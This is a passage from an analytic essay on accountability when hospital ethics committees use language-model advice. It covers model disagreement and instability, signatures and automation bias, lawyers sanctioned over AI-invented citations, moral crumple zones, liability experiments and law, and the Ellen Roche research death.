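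Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because the models answered "no" more often than "yes". Models that answered at random, but with the panel's average rate of "yes" answers, would agree about 53.6% of the time. Fleiss's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models achieved. Here it is (0.790 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

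Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It answered yes 16.7% of the time, while the other four models answered yes 39% to 44% of the time. In 19 dilemmas, one model disagreed with the other four, and in 13 of these that model was Llama. Judging by the published counts, the other four disagreed with each other in only 12% to 14% of comparisons. A hospital might still choose a small model like Llama because it can run on the hospital's own computers, which keeps patients' details in the building.

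Naming the model isn't enough to recover its answer later. Depending on the model, all three runs gave the same answer on 85% to 100% of the dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1, the least stable, changed its answer on 9 of 60, even though the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible. If the committee saved only the prompt, someone who ran it again after a complaint might get a different recommendation.

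The committee also needs to save the model's reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven dilemmas to which every model answered no, and in two of them the models' main justifications differed materially. A hospital that changed models might get the same recommendation for Mr D. and not notice that it now rested on an argument the committee never considered.

They also suggest reporting a model's stated confidence. The median ranged from 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the dilemmas had no agreed answers, so nobody can tell which figure was better justified. A committee would do better to leave such a number out of its record, because a later reader could mistake it for a measure of the quality of the advice.

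The study has other limits. Its dilemmas had a median length of 18 words and omitted most of what an ethics consultant would ask about. Each model had to answer yes or no, so none could recommend, for example, two more weeks on the ventilator. The three researchers who prepared the cases included no trained ethicist. Agreement between models does not make an answer right, and it might differ on full cases. Models might agree more because the details favour one side, or less because there is more to weigh. The audit also compared different companies' models rather than successive versions of one, so the case for recording the version depends on other evidence, such as the Japanese pilot, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o performed very differently on the same extraction task.

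### Whether signing makes people check

A signature identifies who answers for the recommendation. Hospitals may also hope that it makes the signer more careful. Moving the signature to the top of the form does not seem to strengthen this effect. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form cheated less than people who signed at the bottom, and some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, found no effect in five new variations on the experiment with 4,559 people or in a direct replication with 1,235. The following year, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that data in the original paper's field experiment, on the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer, had been fabricated. The journal then retracted the paper.

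That research was about lying, whereas a committee member who signs an analysis she has barely read usually believes it is sound. Still, nobody should expect moving the signature line to make her more careful. Asking for her view first is different, because she has to give a reason that others can later compare with her vote.

The evidence on accountability is more encouraging but less consistent. Having to justify themselves helped the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, but Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found no such benefit in a task closer to committee work. Their 93 participants, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could see this only by opening the applicants' details.

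One group learned that they were responsible for the choice under EU data protection law and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), but did not check significantly more. Another group learned that similar systems made errors. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group and 10.5 in the group told they were responsible.

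The warning did not lead to significantly better choices, although people who checked more tended to choose better across the experiment. People who received the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from responsibility, and nobody in the study had to face a rejected applicant. But Kupfer and colleagues made people feel more responsible and saw no clear increase in checking. This slightly favours the view that the professional pilots who felt accountable in *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, were more careful people to begin with.

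In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka also found that telling people how they are likely to go wrong helps. Students flying a simulated aircraft received six false instructions from an automated aid, although their gauges and map were always right. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 false instructions. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. Students who had learned about the two typical errors, missing what the aid fails to report and obeying it when it is wrong, followed 2.59.

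Printing "the signer must verify this analysis" on a form therefore looks like a weak safeguard. A note beside the signature might work better if it described a fault the validators had found, such as "In testing, this tool left out a relative's objection in four of 30 cases." The note would need updating with every new version of the tool, and members might stop noticing it after a few months.

Accountability can also make people more confident without making them right. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a managerial setting, accountable people were more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. A chair's firm defence of a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that she examined it.

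Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are also hard to meet. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that people in most workplaces know who will judge them. If a hospital does bring in an outside ethicist to question members, she should be able to ask about any entry in the record, including members' first views. People who expect questions only about the conclusion have little reason to prepare for others.

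### Lawyers who signed for cases that did not exist

The legal profession has long experience of relying on signatures. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can punish a lawyer who didn't make one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up the cases. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, LoDuca signed another filing, with texts attached that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

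The case was widely reported, so later offenders had little excuse. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a lawyer in Alabama added false citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and neither he nor the colleagues named on the motions checked the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many similar cases to cite.

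Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material that AI had invented. It listed several hundred by the end of 2025 and more than a thousand in 2026. Many of these decisions concern people who represented themselves and so had no law licence at risk. The increase doesn't show that lawyers had become more careless, because more people were using chatbots and judges had learned what to look for. But the cases do show that a duty to check, even when backed by penalties, does not ensure that people check.

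An ethics committee has even less to rely on. Opposing lawyers look up each other's cases, but nobody is paid to look for weak points in advice about Mr D. A signature would give better evidence of checking if the signer had to record something she could learn only by doing the work. In the specimen, this is the chaplain's call to the shelter. LoDuca's second filing showed that a model can also fabricate supporting material, so the entry should point to something outside the model's output, such as a page of the chart or a person who will remember the conversation.

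### One signer or several

If one signature is a weak safeguard, adding a second may not help much. Skitka's study tested a similar arrangement, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls, the co-pilot did multiplication problems that represented other duties, and both were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students working alone, either by following false instructions or by missing events the aid failed to announce.

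Second signers on an ethics committee also have other work, and each signer can assume that the other has read the chart. *Johnson v. Dunn* suggests that professionals whose names are on the same document may rely on each other in this way. If all four members sign identical statements under Mr D.'s recommendation, a reader will know that four people approved it but not which of them checked anything.

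There are still good reasons to involve more than one person. A single signer may lack the knowledge to check every part, and a hospital can easily make her the scapegoat for a fault in the summary. She may also have left the hospital by the time somebody asks about the recommendation. Having several people sign the same statement handles these problems badly, because it spreads the blame without showing who can explain each part.

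In the specimen, the coordinator signs for the summary, and the chair signs for the recommendation and its reasons. If the summary misstates Mr D.'s prognosis, the coordinator answers for the mistake, and the chair answers for whether she should have checked so important a fact. The chair's signature has to cover the whole argument, because otherwise each person could defend a part while nobody defended how the committee combined them. The other members remain answerable for their own judgments because their votes and reasons are recorded. The chair's deputy should also attend the discussion, so that someone can answer if the chair is away.

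This arrangement needs an exception for a chair who is outvoted. If three members had wanted to withdraw Mr D.'s ventilator and she had not, she could not honestly sign for their reasons. Courts avoid this problem by having a judge from the majority write the opinion. The committee could do the same, with the chair signing only to confirm that the meeting followed its rules and that the record is accurate.

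### What a fuller record costs

A committee with forty minutes for six cases can't complete the full specimen form for each one. It should reserve the form for cases in which the model analysed the ethical question or a mistake could be irreversible. When staff used the tool only to check for missing documents, one line naming the task and version is enough.

Longer records can also become defensive. In *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences*, a German psychiatrist described pressure to make patients look sicker in their notes so that health insurers would not review the case or withhold payment. An ethics committee that writes mainly for a future lawyer might similarly fill pages with assurances that it carefully considered every option. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third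 party's preferences can make the decision itself worse. A committee could choose the option easiest to defend. Limiting each reason in the record to two or three sentences would discourage padding, though it wouldn't remove the fear of being sued.

That fear has some basis. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. State laws protect some hospital committee records, but the protection varies and may not cover an ethics committee's file, let alone a note in the patient's chart. If Mr D. suffered through two more weeks and then died, a lawyer acting for his estate would look first at the nurse's dissent. She might have kept quiet if she had foreseen this. But without her entry, the doctors would have had less warning that he seemed to be in pain, and the others would have had less evidence that they had considered it. The hospital's lawyers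 should tell members before they start which records a court may see, and nobody should promise them confidentiality that the law doesn't provide.

Saving every prompt creates another copy of very private material. The committee can keep the full text in one restricted log and put only the entry number in the chart. It should set a date for deleting old entries and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains.

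Patients may now read the notes that remain in the chart. Since April 2021, US federal rules have required that patients have free and immediate online access to eight types of clinical notes, including consultation notes. This practice, known as open notes, is also standard in several Scandinavian countries, according to *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*. In the United Kingdom, patients have been able to read their general practitioners' notes through the National Health Service app since 2022.

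Some ethics services have put their notes behind an internal firewall, where patients can't see them. In *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes*, Childers, Marron and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear whether the US rules permit this and argue that it defeats the rules' purpose. They favour sharing the notes except in rare cases, when the consultation has little to do with the patient's own care or the information is likely to do the patient disproportionate harm. They also warn that keeping two versions of a note can destroy trust if the patient finds out.

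Patients can catch mistakes that the committee missed. In a 2020 study cited by Childers and colleagues, about 20% of patients who read their outpatient notes found a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. No comparable figure exists for ethics notes, but a relative might notice an omission in a model's summary. In the stroke case, an open note could have shown the family, while there was still time to object, that the recommendation rested on one remark. The daughter could probably have read it online if she was her father's legal representative. The brother might have had no access, so the committee would still have had to ask him directly.

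Open notes make careful wording more important. The nurse's remark about Mr D.'s grimacing would be painful for a relative to read without warning, but deleting it would hide her reason for dissenting. Someone should offer to go through the note with the family before it appears online. Childers and colleagues also suggest recording several people's accounts instead of a single clinical summary. This suits a record that involves a model, because readers can compare the model's summary with what each person said. However, it takes longer, and relatives may not want their words in a chart that other family members can read.

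A committee can defensibly keep a restricted file alongside the chart note if the two are consistent and the note mentions the file. The chart note should give the recommendation, the reasons, any dissent and a plain statement of what the model did. The file can hold the prompt, the full output and the members' first views, and the hospital should disclose these on request unless it has a specific reason not to.

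None of this helps Mr D., who cannot read his notes and has no one to read them for him. Patients without a surrogate lose the check that open notes provide, and a model's summary is likely to contain the least about them. For these patients, the hospital could ask an outside patient advocate to read the full record within two days of the meeting. The advocate should be able to send the case back to the committee before the doctors withdraw the ventilator.

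## Answering for a recommendation after harm

Suppose Mr D. died in pain during his two extra weeks on the ventilator. Someone with the full record could work out who decided what, but the first people to hear of a death rarely have the record. After accidents with complicated machines, people in that position have often blamed whoever was nearest the controls.

### The person nearest the controls

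*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming an operator who had little control protects the automated system, because the fault appears to be the operator's and not the system's.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and the water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no light in the control room showed this. The operators had to guess the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and turned off the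 remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators did make mistakes, but the plant's managers had known about the blocked filters for weeks and had ordered valve tests done in a way that saved time and money. The plant's designers had also built a control room that misled the people in it.

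Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the plane. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his controls, and they had only four minutes and twenty seconds to recover. Airbus knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots.

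Elish traces part of this blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under this definition. A vendor benefits from a similar definition when its ethics tool counts as safe because "a committee reviews every output".

Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident. Ethics advice rarely gets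 news coverage, so a hospital usually has time to investigate before anyone is blamed, though it may also feel less pressure to investigate.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to medicine. They fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability for advice they had no part in producing, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. In England, an injured patient will find it much easier to prove that a doctor was careless than to prove a defect in opaque software. The doctor's employer will normally pay, because it is vicariously liable, meaning that it must compensate people for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong. But the patient must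 first prove that the doctor was at fault, so the doctor has a finding of negligence against her even if she pays nothing.

### When the term fits a committee

The chair in the stroke case was in a much better position than the Air France pilots. She could take a day or more, consult the chart, telephone the brother, or refuse to sign. If she accepted a weak argument despite having time to read it, she can rightly be blamed.

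Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, describe a dilemma that many clinicians face. A vendor tells a doctor that its system can find things she would miss, but also that she must catch its mistakes. She is at fault if she follows bad advice or rejects good advice, and she can't inspect the system's reasoning to tell which she is doing. A committee is usually in a better position, because its members can learn more about the patient than the model was given and can read the argument they have to judge. The text may not reflect how the model computed its answer, but they can still decide whether the argument is good.

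Some faults are outside the chair's control, however. Suppose the vendor rewrote the tool's standing instructions without telling anyone, and the tool began to omit relatives' objections from its summaries. If the hospital blamed the chair for that change, it would be using her as a moral crumple zone. The brother could still reasonably ask her why nobody had called him.

People can also have time and authority on paper but not in practice. A chair with forty minutes for six cases can refuse to sign, but if she refuses every week, the hospital will probably replace her. If she signs, the chief medical officer answers for the workload, but she still answers for letting families believe that the committee had reviewed the advice properly. A junior ethicist who signs under orders has a better excuse than the chair.

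I would therefore use the term to excuse a signer from blame for whatever she could neither find out nor change, including pressure she could not reasonably resist. She should still have to explain what she did. The term is little excuse for someone who could have refused but found it easier to sign.

### Whom people blame

Elish wrote about how the public and the press assign blame. Experiments with mock jurors, who judge an imaginary lawsuit, come closer to showing who would win in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one that Michael Bernstein led with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed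 the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Information about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

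The order of work also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it once beforehand. The experiment didn't examine why, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses something.

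Committee members who record their views before opening the model's analysis might expect similar leniency, but the radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. A hospital could adopt this practice purely for legal protection without giving its patients better advice.

Another group of experiments tested whether doctors are less likely to be held liable if they follow an AI's advice or if they reject it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, and a higher rating means that the doctor is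 less likely to be liable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new samples in 2023.

| What the AI recommended and the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
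| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In every sample, people thought best of the doctor who accepted standard advice and worst of the one who rejected it. Among Americans, the gap shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The advantage of agreeing with AI may be fading, although the samples may also have differed in other ways. Accepting an unusual recommendation made little or no difference. Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These doctors also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31).

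These results suggest that a jury would be harder on a committee that rejected a model's advice than on one that followed it. It eventually becomes clear who was right about a brain bleed, but Mr D.'s two extra weeks would not settle who was right about him, and jurors with nothing else to judge the committee by might use the model's recommendation. The committee's best protection would be its written reason for rejecting the advice, along with the validators' figures on how often the tool leaves things out. Without that protection, members will learn that it is safer to agree with the model, whatever they think of its argument.

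*Responsibility and Trust in AI-Mediated Communication* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants chatted with a partner through either an ordinary messaging app or one in which an AI suggested replies. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and made the conversation go well or badly. Afterwards, participants divided responsibility for the result among themselves, the partner and the AI. The participants were 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. When the conversation went badly, participants gave the AI some of the responsibility that the partner would otherwise have received. Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a "moral crumple zone", reversing Elish's meaning of the term.

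Several differences could explain the opposite result. Bernstein's participants could decide only for or against the radiologist, while Hohenstein and Jung's could assign the AI a share of the responsibility. The AI had found the bleed in the case where participants most often decided against the radiologist, whereas in the chat it might have caused the trouble. A radiologist also has a professional duty to get the diagnosis right, while a stranger in a chat has no duty to be good company. No experiment has varied all of these together, so we can't tell which matters most.

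When people can name several responsible parties, they spread responsibility but still name the professional most often. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey about an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Hospitals may still face more complaints when AI is involved. According to a summary by Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people were more willing to hold a hospital responsible and consider suing it when a mishap involved AI than when it involved only a doctor. The effect was weaker if the doctor had actively worked with the AI. The stroke patient's brother might therefore blame the software at first and still sue the hospital.

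### Members and institutions in court

To win a negligence case in an American or English court, the brother would generally have to show that someone owed the patient a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused harm. Causation is hard to prove with ethics advice, because doctors and relatives can disregard it. Some laws also protect committee members directly, such as Maryland's, which shields those who give advice in good faith. Good faith usually means honesty, so a member who honestly trusted an analysis she had barely read might be protected. In Texas, doctors and hospitals that follow the statutory review procedure are immune from liability for stopping treatment. A family could then have no one to sue, even if the committee reasoned badly.

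Members of a research review board might be sued personally over a study they reviewed. In *Robertson v. McGee*, participants in a melanoma vaccine trial at the University of Oklahoma sued the board members individually, along with the investigator, university officials and the sponsor. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the federal research rules don't give participants a right to sue. He didn't decide whether the members had been careless, and participants can still bring negligence claims under state law. Institutions are more likely to be sued than board members. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), which concerned a study of lead paint in children's homes, Maryland's highest court held that a research institution can owe its participants a duty of care.

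Juries have sometimes sided with the professionals in hospital ethics cases. In *Gilgunn v. Massachusetts General Hospital* (1995), doctors had written a do-not-resuscitate order for a comatose woman against her daughter's wishes and with the support of the ethics committee's chair. The jury found that the woman would have wanted resuscitation but that it would have been futile, and decided for the hospital and its doctors.

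A hospital can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate adviser. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. A hospital whose ethics tool misstated the law to a family would be in much the same position.

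*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. These are claims, not judgments, and they concern treatment rather than ethics advice.

### Whether bad ethics advice is a defect

Vendors are harder to hold liable than hospitals, but *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, shows one way to do it. A job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which made it their agent. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Her reasoning would apply better to a research office that lets a tool classify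 studies as exempt than to a hospital committee that debates the tool's advice. It also relies on employment law that covers an employer's agents, and ethics review has no equivalent statute.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and it can order the vendor to disclose evidence. The vendor's contract with the hospital may cap what the hospital can recover, but it can't limit a patient's claim under the directive. Lawton and colleagues explain that in English law, software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product under the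 Consumer Protection Act 1987.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that require proof of fault, such as a negligence claim against a hospital. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a breach of duty had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules.

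Even a strict product liability law helps a harmed patient only if the advice counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In 2021 the EU's highest court, applying the older directive, held that a newspaper was not defective when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such, including the content of e-books. A vendor could argue that a paragraph of ethical advice is information too. A patient's lawyer would reply that an e-book reader only displays text, while an ethics tool exists to generate it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a related distinction in a suit over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims about a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's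 design rather than the ideas in its messages.

The distinction helps with the stroke case. If the tool left out the brother's objection when it was in the notes, or misquoted state law, people can check the error, so it looks like a defect. The weight the tool gave the old remark looks more like an opinion. But if the tool reverses its recommendation when the coordinator rewords the question, and the vendor never warned the hospital about this, I think that should count as a defect, because a lawyer could demonstrate the instability without proving which recommendation was right.

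The family would also need to show damage. The directive covers death and physical or medically recognised psychological injury, but not the wrong of overriding someone's wishes. American courts have often been reluctant to treat continued life as an injury. A mistake that keeps Mr D. on a ventilator for too long may therefore cost a hospital less than one that ends his life too soon, which gives a committee worried about liability a reason to favour treatment that a patient might not want.

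### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was 24 and worked as a technician at the Johns Hopkins asthma centre. In 2001 she volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. In May she inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved for inhalation. She developed a cough, her lungs failed, and she died in June.

An inquiry should start with what people could have known. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage. The investigator had consulted textbooks and searched PubMed, a medical research database that then went back only to 1966. Federal investigators concluded that routine searches and recent textbooks would have revealed the danger.

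It should then ask what each party did with the information it had. The research board asked about the drug's safety and accepted the investigator's answer, which relied on a few small studies. It also approved a consent form that did not tell volunteers that inhaling the drug was experimental. The first volunteer to inhale the drug developed a cough, and the investigator did not promptly report this to the board before continuing the study, in which Roche was the third volunteer to inhale it.

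Federal officials also found that the university's boards had approved most studies without discussing them individually at a full meeting. In July 2001 the officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The university settled with Roche's family on private terms.

Suppose the investigator had used a language model to search for known dangers and had pasted its summary, which listed none, into the application.

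| Question for the inquiry | Answer in 2001 | Answer if a model had done the search |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to look for known dangers? | The investigator | The investigator |
| Why did the search miss the old papers? | The database began in 1966, and the other sources he used didn't fill the gap | Nobody may know, unless the product saved its queries and sources |
| Could the board have noticed the gap? | Yes, by asking which years the search covered | Yes, but a confident summary might not prompt the question |
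| Who should have acted on the first volunteer's cough? | The investigator | The investigator |
| Who answers for approving the risk? | The board | The board |
| Who might have to pay? | The university | The university and possibly the vendor |

Most of the answers stay the same, because the investigator's duty to look for dangers came from his role, not his method. He wouldn't have been in a moral crumple zone either, since he could have asked a librarian to repeat the search. The explanation, however, changes a lot. A PubMed search has a starting date, and anyone can run it again. A model that answers from its training alone performs no search, yet it can still write "no reports of lung toxicity". A model with a search tool may be easier to audit than a person in a library, if the product keeps its log.

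The board's check would also be weaker if the board used a tool from the same vendor. The board might then see the same summary twice and mistake the repetition for confirmation. An inquiry would have to ask the vendor what both tools could search, and whether any other customer had reported a gap.

Asking a model about hexamethonium today can't show us how one would have done before Roche's death. Accounts of her death are probably in its training documents, so it may answer correctly because of them. A fairer test would use another drug whose danger is reported only in obscure old papers.

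An inquiry into the stroke case would first have to establish who did what. Because no paper was overlooked, it would then have to ask the chair why the remark outweighed everything else, and judge whether a careful committee could give her answer.

When an ethics committee's recommendation is followed by harm, someone outside the committee has to review it. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's rules, set in advance, for who is liable for an AI misdiagnosis. The developer is liable for a proven design flaw or a known error that it failed to correct, the clinician for skipping the required checks or overriding a correct recommendation, and the hospital for training and logs. The hospital's ethics committee helps to review what happened. If the disputed advice came from that committee, it would be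 reviewing itself, so a hospital that copies these rules should bring in ethicists from elsewhere. It should also drop the penalty for overriding correct advice, because no one can establish which ethical advice was correct, and the penalty would give committee members another reason to agree with the model.

### Paying and explaining

Enterprise liability would make the hospital legally responsible for its whole ethics service, instead of the individuals who work in it. The brother could sue one organisation without first proving whether the coordinator, the chair or the software was at fault. The hospital also controls the workload and the choice of tool, so it can act on what it learns. But the vendor would have little reason to improve the tool unless the hospital could recover some of the money from the vendor. The lawsuit would be simpler, but if the brother still had to prove that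 the advice was negligent, the main difficulty would be much the same.

Risk pooling spreads the cost more widely. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pay into insurance schemes priced on actuarial estimates of risk. The pool could pay an injured patient while the contributors worked out their shares. But insurers set prices from the frequency and cost of past claims, and nobody has those figures for ethics advice. A pool could begin with flat contributions and charge vendors more if their tools did badly in validators' tests for omitted facts.

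Smith, Birchley and Ives mention risk pooling as one part of a wider scheme, but they argue that it still matters who is responsible even when the patient is compensated. A lawsuit can damage a clinician professionally and personally even if she never pays, and a company that is never liable can profit from a flawed product. They argue that a vendor shares moral responsibility because it freely chose to sell the system and could foresee that the system would sometimes be wrong and that clinicians would sometimes miss the errors. In their view, the vendor can't remove that responsibility by warning users to check the output, because it knows that users are imperfect. This seems right for factual errors, but the vendor's share is smaller for moral judgments, because the committee had everything it needed to disagree.

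No-fault compensation pays people for certain injuries whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand runs such a scheme for injuries caused by medical treatment, and it covers participants in many clinical trials, though not in trials run mainly for a manufacturer's benefit. A scheme like this would suit a case like Roche's, where the injury was physical and its connection with the study was fairly clear. In the United States, the federal research rules don't require institutions to compensate injured participants. For studies that involve more than minimal risk, they only require the consent form to explain whether compensation is available.

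The same scheme would work badly for hospital ethics advice. The stroke patient's death was a terrible injury unless it followed from his own wishes, in which case it was not an injury. An administrator couldn't decide whether to pay without taking a side in the dispute that the committee was supposed to resolve. A payment might also come without an explanation, which was the first thing the brother asked for.

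A duty to explain would give him that directly. The hospital would have to arrange a meeting within, say, 30 days, where the chair would give the committee's reasons, describe what the model contributed and answer questions. England's related duty of candour already requires healthcare organisations to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. A duty to explain ethics advice should go further and apply even when nobody admits a mistake. In research, the board should owe this duty to the participant or her family, because under present rules it gives its reasons to the investigator but usually not to the participant.

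This duty would cost little, but there needs to be a consequence when a chair has no reasons to give. The hospital could be required to admit this in writing, pay for an independent review of the case and, if the patient is still alive, reconsider the recommendation at once. I would put this duty first and have the hospital alone pay for proven harm, with a right to recover the vendor's share. The family would then have a right to reasons without having to win a case, though compensation could still depend on what a court can establish.

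The main practical obstacle is fear of lawsuits. Most American states keep expressions of sympathy out of court, but many of them still allow an admission of fault as evidence. A hospital lawyer may therefore advise the chair to say only that she is sorry for the family's loss. A law that created the duty could bar families from using an apology as proof of negligence but still let them use the facts and reasons in the record. The chair could then tell the brother, without first getting a lawyer's approval, that she had given the old remark too much weight.
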